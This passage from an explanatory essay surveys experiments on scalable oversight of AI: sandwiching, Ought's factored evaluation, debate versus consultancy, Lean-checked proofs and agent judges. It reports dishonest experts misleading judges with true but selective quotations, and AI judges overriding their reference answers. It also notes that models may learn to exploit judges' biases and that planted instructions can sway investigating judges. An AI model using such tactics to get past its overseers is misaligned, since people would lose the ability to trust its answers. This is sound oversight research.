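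Bowman and colleagues developed the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) and tested a simple version. Participants answered exam-style questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, and questions from QuALITY with too little time to read the passage. They could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. Participants did substantially better with the assistant than alone, and better than the assistant alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that both this study and their own used fixed correct answers in place of the expert group. Their study also used language models in place of the non-experts to save time and money.

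A sandwiching test needs two baselines, the participants' score alone and the assistant's score alone. The second matters because a participant who copied every answer from the assistant would get the assistant's score without overseeing anything. Suppose participants alone score 55%, the assistant 65%, the two together 75%, and experts 90%. The method closes 57% of the gap between participants and experts, but 40% of the gap between the assistant and experts. The 40% figure is the better guide to what the human judgment added.

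### Missing information and missing ability

A judge who can't see the text is in the same position as the patient who hasn't seen the eye clinic's records. Hiding a text represents the accounting question less well, because there the judge had all the facts and still couldn't grade the answer.

Kenton and colleagues criticise earlier debate experiments on these grounds. Most used one reading task and a judge who saw only short verified quotes, whereas very capable AI systems will probably outdo people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in knowledge of facts. The team therefore added tasks with no hidden article, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge's only disadvantage is being a weaker model than the expert. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played the experts in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5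 itself. Having a hidden article seems to matter, since debate lifted judges above their floor when there was an article to quote from, but brought small gains or none when there wasn't.

Experimenters who test for missing ability also can't measure a ceiling, meaning how well the same judge would do when fully informed, because there is no article to hand over. They have to rely on labels from someone more able than the judge. Such people exist for school mathematics and postgraduate chemistry, but no one could label questions that only an AI system can answer.

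Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided giving their experts a text that the judges couldn't see. Instead, they had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before people with no expertise in the topic and before models that score lower on standard benchmarks. They acknowledge that benchmark scores are a limited measure of the gap. But a general lead in capability has the advantage of including skill at persuasion. They warn that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit their judges' prior beliefs and biases. The experts in Ought's tests were people, with ordinary human skill at persuasion.

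The expert in a hidden-text test also has an unusually easy job, because she has read the article and knows which answer is right even when her role is to defend the other one. A more capable AI working on an open question may be wrong and argue for its mistake without meaning to mislead. Experimenters can partly reproduce this by letting the expert choose which answer to defend, as Kenton and colleagues did in some conditions. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and then nothing in their exchange would alert the judge.

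In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues tried to measure what happens to oversight as the gap widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. From curves fitted to the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general capability if each model in a chain oversaw the next, stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding flaws planted in code, and 9.4% for a war game. All four fell as the lead grew.

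These are extrapolations from games, and the large differences between them suggest that no single success rate applies to oversight in general. They also imply that a test at one size of gap is a poor guide to the next size up. Kenton and colleagues varied the gap by changing the judge. Ought intended to vary it by changing what the experts had read, from articles to books and then to anything Google could find. The last step, and the only one in which the judge would lack ability rather than information, was to bring in experts whose concepts a judge couldn't learn in the time available.

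A failure in a hidden-text test is more informative than a success. If judges can't find the right answer when they lack only an article they could have read in twenty minutes, they are unlikely to find it against an expert whose reasons they couldn't follow. Methods for checking mathematics may be an exception, because a proof can be correct without quoting anything, so a method could fail this test and still work on proofs.

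### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they belong to 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The judges were the world's mathematicians, and nothing was hidden from them. Anyone could download the proofs, but some were 170 to 200 pages long, and very few people could follow any given one.

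OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. A mathematician who can't follow the argument can still use Lean to confirm that the formal statement is true. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

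The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae says that outside experts detected the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at OpenAI. This disagreement matters for oversight because only Infobae's account would show outside judges finding the expert's mistake.

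Outsiders had examined only a small part of the release, so the three withdrawals in 722 (0.4%) don't establish its error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about those without Lean versions, which were the majority. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, readers don't have the track record that Goldman considered a novice's best evidence.

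Even specialists found some of the manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Others were kinder. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told reporters that the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

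Additional AI checking helps, but a clean report from an AI checker is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own review had missed the mistakes and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error in an early draft of a mathematician's AI-assisted proof after twelve rounds of checks by leading models had found none. The conjecture had been open for over 55 years. These case studies don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms or how many errors it misses.

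### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the judge

With Lean, the judge no longer needs most of the mathematical ability that one part of the task would otherwise require. The judge must still make sure that the formal statement means what the theorem means, which is often harder than it looks. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains the main statements of fifty papers, which people translated into Lean and reviewed. AI audits then found translation mistakes for eleven papers. For seven others, the audits found that the published theorem was itself false as stated, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing. A larger repository of formal statements had recorded 511 corrections for 3,604 statements by October 2026.

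A correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a school-level example using the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this factorisation gives −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A judge who rewarded a written proof whenever its Lean version passed would have rewarded the faulty one.

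Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The company had announced that proof in September, before the 722 manuscripts. In one case, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper has to check the paper.

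*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 prominent families from the October release. Of these, 19 carried a label for a formalised main result, and five more had only a companion result in Lean. An inattentive judge could easily mistake a formalised companion result for a formalised main result. AI systems did the initial readings and nobody ran the Lean code, so the counts are a guide to the labels and don't confirm the proofs.

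Checking a proof in Lean helps a judge in much the same way as verifying a quotation from an article. A verified quotation shows that the words are in the article, and the judge decides whether they answer the question. A Lean check shows that the formal statement follows, and the judge decides whether it is the statement the asker cared about. Both decisions are much easier than the original one. For the manuscripts without a Lean version, specialists have to work through long proofs, with no informed judge or known answer to compare with.

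Late in October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the sense mathematicians require. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, the Hindustan Times article reports. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until the committee releases it, other mathematicians are in the same position as Ought's judge, with an expert's claim and a text they aren't allowed to read. Publication would give them the missing information, but most of them would still be unable to check it.

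## Giving the judge evidence that can be checked

Lean replaces the judge's original decision with an easier one. Proof checkers work for few questions, but an asker can often break a judgment that is too hard into smaller, manageable ones. Ought calls this factored evaluation.

### Splitting up the surgery question

Expert B advises surgery because it will pay for itself within ten years. The person with the glasses can't judge that advice as a whole. Suppose they ask B for the reasons for it, and B replies that the operation costs $4,000, glasses and contact lenses cost $500 a year, one operation in 200 at the clinic leads to serious complications, and nothing about the person's eyes makes the risk higher than usual.

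The asker can settle the first two points with a price list and old receipts. B's sum works out if the receipts come to $500 a year, or $5,000 over ten years of glasses, but not if they come to $200 a year. For the complication rate, B can quote a line from the clinic's annual report, and the asker only has to check that it gives the figure B claims. The point about the asker's own eyes is still too hard to check directly, so the asker questions B further about it. B might answer that the extra risk comes mainly from thin corneas, and that the asker's last eye test shows corneas of normal thickness. The asker can check the first claim against a medical guideline and the second against the test report. Only the asker can decide whether a 1-in-200 risk is worth taking to save $1,000.

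The asker accepts B's answer if every piece holds and rejects it if any piece fails, without having to estimate surgical risk. Different people can also judge different pieces, whereas in debate one judge sees the whole exchange. But B chose the pieces, so someone else has to be able to object if B leaves something out. For example, if many patients need glasses again after a few years, the sum is wrong, and B's list omits this.

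Ought began with a more ambitious idea, factored generation, in which people split up a task, delegated the parts and assembled an answer from the results. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation. Participants would judge, for example, whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request to list the nouns in a sentence, rather than list the nouns themselves. Ought reasoned that if experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild those answers from small parts, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. The switch also suited machine learning, because developers can use a judgment about which of two answers is better as a reward, whereas a worked example gives a model something to imitate.

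### The album-review game

Ought tested factored evaluation in 2019 with a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. The overall question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, read the whole review and each gave an answer. The malicious expert tried to win with a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, so he never saw the whole review. He could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing between their answers. The experts could argue as they liked, but their quotations and the positions they gave for them in the text had to be accurate.

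Each question started a new round of the game. If the judge asked whether the reviewer liked the singing, for example, both experts answered, and a different judge, working under the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest. That judge could ask more questions if he needed to. A chain of questions ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking another, perhaps because the only issue left was whether one quoted sentence was praise. His choice then went back to the judge who had asked the question.

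The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research edited by Rohin Shah, explains why Ought gave the malicious expert advantages that the honest one lacked. The method has to work against every trick a malicious expert could try, and human players may not think of the best ones. If the honest expert still won despite the disadvantage, that would be stronger evidence that honesty is the better strategy.

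The experiments never got that far. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably, even for album reviews. One obstacle was the size of the tree of questions. If every judge used all six questions, four levels of judges would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 verdicts to settle one review. In the worst real case, players asked 42 subquestions and 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months, but the first judge never got to make his choice. The expert gets no reward from an unfinished tree. Ought's remedy was to have the two experts agree to explore a single branch and each concede the rest, which would cut the four-level tree to four verdicts.

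Participants also made ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question, and these add up in a tree. If a result depends on ten independent judgments, each right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Giving each question to three people and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy of each judgment to 97.2% and the chance that all ten are right to 75%, but it triples the work. Ought concluded that it needed such voting to keep the malicious expert from ever winning because someone made a mistake.

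Ought had also hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning experts through practice. Mostly they found tactics specific to Pitchfork reviews and the rules of this game. A few ideas were more general, such as splitting each answer into separate claims and demanding evidence for each, asking the experts what procedure the judge should follow, or having the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before judging began. Ought thought none of these sufficient on its own. In the newsletter, Shah found the work too exploratory to support big conclusions, but took the shortage of good strategies as a reason to train the human judges.

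### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought used arguments written in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a "claim tree" to support the claim, even if it was false. At depth 1, the tree consisted of the claim and some short quotations. At depth 2, the quotations supported subclaims, which supported the main claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

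Each judge saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates, and the step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. The whole argument passed only if every step did.

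The table applies this rule to a small invented tree for the claim about gender relations, with a threshold of 50%.

| Step | Four estimates (%) | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations support "the heroine makes the main decisions" | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Quotations support "the film mocks its sexist characters" | 30, 50, 70, 80 | 45 | 60 |
| The two subclaims support the main claim | 65, 75, 85, 95 | 72.5 | 80 |

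The second step scores 45% at the 25th percentile and the whole claim fails, but at the median all three steps pass and the claim counts as true. Ought preferred settings that gave weight to the sceptics because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. The judges tended to be credulous, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

The full experiment covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true, whether it was true or false. For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

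| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim only (depth 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. It rejected the other 14 true claims and 24 of the 25 false ones.

Ought chose the percentile and threshold that gave a precision of 0.91 after seeing the data. The depth-0 row shows how much this can inflate precision. Those judges knew nothing, yet the best setting produced perfect precision by accepting two claims that both happened to be true. The sample behind the 0.91 is also small. Ten right out of eleven is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%. Three other settings that Ought reported for depth 2 gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55,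 while rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the verdicts as a reward. With the fitted settings, the judges accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones. By the acceptance formula, each extra point of accuracy would raise an expert's acceptance rate by 0.38 points. When Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, judges accepted half of the true claims and, by its count, nine of the 25 false ones. The gain per point of accuracy would then be only 0.14 points, about the same as with Kumar and colleagues' blind judges.

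Judges could evidently still spot some bad steps. When Ought scored each step at the 25th percentile, the weakest step fell below 25% in nine of the trees for false claims and one of the trees for true claims. But Ought's employees had written both the claims and the trees, and had chosen claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Even so, depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1, although some depth-2 judges saw more text. The case for factored evaluation depends on deeper trees doing better, since a short tree can't hold a long argument. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) shared the findings on the forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, later commented that they did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no follow-up.

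### What a true quotation can hide

The individual mistakes were more informative than the averages. In one case, the expert falsely claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and supported the claim with two genuine quotations from the review: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear to anyone who read the whole review, which mentions that one of the activists is a college graduate.

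Ought described the pattern in terms of probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole text. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

To undo the damage, the second expert would have needed a quotation of about 200 characters with the same effect as the full review of perhaps 5,000, and often there wasn't one. Suppose the review contains five separate hints that the activists are adults, and each divides the odds on the claim by 1.7. Starting from 60%, all five bring its probability down to just under 10%, but any one alone leaves it at 47%. A judge who sees the two quotations and one hint is therefore still undecided, even though the expert hasn't lied.

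Kumar and colleagues' judge did nearly as well with a few sentences from the source as with all of it, but software had picked those sentences for their closeness to the answer. Ought's judges instead depended on an expert who wanted the false claim to pass and an opponent who could reply only with quotations.

That restriction also caused a problem when the flaw was an omission. In another tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Each seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement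 to the politics. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because no sentence in the review shows that the connection is missing.

Judges wrongly accepted nine false claims, and Ought believed that in eight of those cases they did so partly because they overlooked missing evidence. It proposed, but had not tested, letting the second expert make his own claims and support them with quotations, so that he could at least write "nothing here shows that the politics pleased the reviewer". The judges also rejected true claims whose evidence was spread thinly through the text. For example, one reviewer's approval was clear from a paragraph about the heroine's bad day, although no single sentence in it praised the film.

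In 2022 DeepMind also used quotations in GopherCite, a language model that supported its answers with verbatim passages from documents it had retrieved. A reader could compare the answer with the passage, which is far easier than researching the question. But a quotation that suggests the wrong thing could still mislead the reader, as such quotations misled Ought's judges.

### Judges that look for evidence themselves

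The expert with the activist claim succeeded partly because he chose what the judge would read. A judge who could search the review for the characters' ages might have found the college graduate in seconds. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), reviews AI judges that can gather evidence themselves. Such a judge picks something to check, runs a search or a program, records the result, and decides whether to check something else or give its verdict.

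You et al. argue that a judge cannot reach some verdicts without evidence it can check. If an AI agent reports that it has repaired a file, the report can look complete while the file is still broken, so the judge has to open the file. If a medical answer recommends a dose, the judge may need the current prescribing information, which neither the answer nor the judge's memory contains. Among 34 tool-using judges they examined closely, the most common tools were code execution and search. Some judges choose their checks by a fixed rule, such as sending all mathematics to a solver. Others search only if the evidence so far is weak, or use each result to choose the next check.

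The benefits are uneven so far. You et al. compared five of these judges with three models trained to reason about answers without fetching anything. On the benchmarks in the table, the judge must pick the better of two answers to a question.

| Judges | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which runs code while reasoning | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Four other judges that run checks | 50.2–66.9 | 44.8–51.9 |
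| Three judges that only reason | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

Only TIR-Judge clearly beat the reasoning models on RM-Bench, and none did on JudgeBench. The comparison is rough because the judges use different underlying models, and because some scores come from the original papers while You and colleagues produced others. These benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of answers that a capable judge can often assess just by reading, so they are a poor test of how well a judge seeks evidence.

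A judge that investigates can also go wrong in new ways. It may check a claim that doesn't matter, find a poor source, or misread a good one, and the record of its checks can make the verdict look well supported anyway. Web pages and files can contain instructions planted to influence it. Every check takes time and money, which is a serious drawback in training, where a model may need many verdicts. The expert has less control over the evidence than in Ought's experiments, but an expert that learns which checks the judge usually runs could still prepare an answer that passes them.

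### When the judge overrules the evidence

Finding the right evidence doesn't help if the judge ignores it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving AI judges reference answers that contradicted what the judges had learned in training. They replaced the correct reference with another name or term, then asked the judge whether an answer agreed with the new reference. In one case they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with a random person unconnected to football. The task requires no knowledge, since the judge only has to compare the answer with the reference.

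Many judges failed anyway. On science questions whose reference answer had been randomly replaced, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and that of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 96.0% to 36.2%, where guessing would score 50%. They made most of these errors by rejecting answers that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, so the judges understood the task but were marking by their own beliefs.

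Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and found that larger models were not reliably better, but their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason at length fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Prompting helped less. With GPT-4o, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the replacement was plausible.

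These judges disregarded the reference even though they were instructed to follow it. Their doubts were reasonable, since a randomly substituted footballer is a strange reference answer, and Krumdick and colleagues found enough faulty references to make some scepticism welcome. But evidence matters most to a reward when the judge is wrong, which is also when the evidence conflicts with the judge's beliefs. If the judge then relies on those beliefs, an expert gets a higher reward for repeating them than for correcting them.

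### Counting only the checks an answer has passed

One response is to set in advance the rule for accepting an answer, so that neither the expert's eloquence nor the judge's opinion can change it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) develops such a rule for a person reviewing a language model's claim. The person may ask for explanations to help decide what to check next, but only passed checks count towards acceptance.

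The judge needs two numbers for each check. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes if he carries out the check correctly, whatever the expert says. The other is c, the lowest chance that he does carry it out correctly. Even if every botched check ended in a pass, a false claim would pass with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by p after each passed check. He rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. He accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk he will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, he needs a value of 20.

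This works because a false claim can't raise the evidence value on average. The value grows by a factor of 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value stays at or below 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. Ville's inequality extends this bound to the whole review, so the expert can't raise the chance above 1 in 20 by adapting to the judge's questions.

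Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a model that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The judge could redo the multiplication, which would expose any error if he made no mistakes himself. They assume he gets it right 93.8% of the time, so this single check could let a false claim through with probability 0.062, above the 5% limit. He could instead run a much smaller test that combines randomly chosen columns and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. If he is about 99% reliable on each test, each pass roughly doubles the evidence value, from 1 to about 2, 4, 8, 15 and 31. The value exceeds 20 after the fifth pass, when the probability of accepting a false claim is at most 0.033.

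The extra checks add safety, but each is another chance for a mistake, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. The advantage of small checks also depends on how hard the full multiplication is. When Zhang and colleagues halved its assumed difficulty, its error bound fell to 0.034 and one check was enough.

The other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one requirement and the judge checks them at random, each check has only a 1% chance of picking that one. With 90% reliability, the judge would need 332 passes in a row to reach a value of 20. Hardly anyone would complete that many checks without a mistake, even if the schedule were perfect. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far more sensible. Random checks are efficient only when each has a good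 chance of exposing an error, as in the multiplication test.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the values of q and c, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the reliability figures in these examples. They have not tested the rule with people. They did study conversations where one language model questioned another, though without prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 67% of the right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The second difference could be chance, but questioning an expert does little good when the judge can't tell whether the replies hold up, because the expert then has no reason to be right.

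By this rule, checking that quotations are genuine is a weaker test than its popularity suggests. An expert who quotes only real sentences always passes, whether the claim is true or false, so q is 1 and the evidence value stays at 1. This would hold even if the activist claim had come with a hundred genuine quotations. Checking whether the review contradicts the claim would have a lower q, but somebody has to find the contradicting sentences, and the expert defending the claim has no reason to look for them.

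## Putting a second expert before the judge

In debate, a second expert argues against the first in front of the judge. The second expert earns a reward for defeating false claims, so it has a reason to look for sentences that contradict them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, in the paper that used handwritten digits. Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one expert.

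### Consultancy and debate, turn by turn

In both procedures the question usually has two possible answers, one of them right. In consultancy, the experimenters choose at random which answer the expert, called the consultant, has to defend. He writes an argument for it, with quotations if he has read a hidden text. The judge knows that the consultant may be defending the wrong answer and can question him for a few rounds before picking an answer.

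In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers. They write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. In the next round, each can read and attack the other's statement. After about three rounds, the judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer. Some versions, called interactive debate, also let the judge question the experts between rounds. Experimenters often allow a consultant twice as many words per turn as each debater, so that the judge has the same amount to read.

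Expert B's case for laser surgery left out patients who need glasses again after a few years. In a consultancy, the asker has to think to ask about them. In a debate, Expert A can raise the point and quote the clinic's follow-up figures. B must then dispute the figures, explain why they don't matter, or leave the objection unanswered.

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an expert who cares only about winning does best by defending the truth as convincingly as possible. The judge's task is easier than finding the lie himself, but it is still demanding. He must be able to tell a sound objection from a false one, because a dishonest expert can accuse an honest one of lying. The honest expert must also be able to find the flaw and explain it in terms the judge can follow.

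In the original proposal, a debater caught in a lie lost automatically. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) dropped this rule in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* because honest debaters make mistakes too. In at least one of their debates, the expert defending the right answer lied because he thought it would help him win.

### Judges who could skim the story

Early tests with people found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for a right or wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if the answer was wrong.

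The 194 judges were online workers with 90 seconds per question. Nobody hid the story from them. They could open it in every condition, but had no time to read it all. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differed in how the wrong option had come to be selected:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy across the three groups (%) |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2 |
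| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0 |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7 |

The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done some harm. The researchers surveyed 91 of the workers, and 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding them too misleading.

The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, so the experiment hardly tested whether a rival can expose a lie. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added a counter-argument to each side. It also picked the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges given the story and quotations but no arguments answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Judges who also read the arguments answered 72.8% correctly before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% after.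 The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign that debate helped.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The experts could quote up to 250 characters in each turn of a debate, from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided whether to hear another. His score was

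log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability he finally gave to the right answer and t the number of times he asked to continue. A judge who ended at 80% after continuing twice scored −0.42 if he was leaning the right way. One who gave the right answer only 5% scored below −4, so false confidence was expensive.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters won 16% of the time. An expert who learned from these verdicts would be rewarded for two in five false arguments under consultancy and about one in six under debate. By the acceptance formula, each extra point of the expert's accuracy would raise acceptance by 0.48 points in consultancy and 0.68 in debate.

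Judges who questioned a human consultant scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Judges of debates between people averaged −0.89. Judges picked the right answer in most consultancies, but they were overconfident and took four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 in debates.

The advantage did not appear when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was the expert. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

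Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo draft each argument sixteen times and had another copy pick the most persuasive draft. The judges, some human and some models, could not see the story. A program checked every quotation. The table shows both studies.

| Experts | Judges | Question only (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | Whole story (%) |
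|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

With model judges, debate recovered a little over 60% of the performance gap and consultancy about 13%. With human debaters and human judges, debate recovered about 80% and consultancy about 56%. People also judged the same kind of debate better than models did.

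Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. The judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, apparently because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The debate result is encouraging for anyone who plans to reward experts for winning debates, but the models had already been through training that favours honesty, and a model without it might lie better.

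Neither study is conclusive. In Michael and colleagues' study, the difference between 84% and 74% is only just significant (p = 0.04). The team also started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy procedure until June, and the participants changed in between. Khan and colleagues say that their result depends on the quotation checker, because without it a dishonest expert could invent another story in which the wrong answer was right.

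### Why hiding the story mattered

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had failed. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't look at the story.

Later evidence counts against the first two. Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also found that judges did equally well with one round and with two. The debaters' skill probably mattered more. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition.

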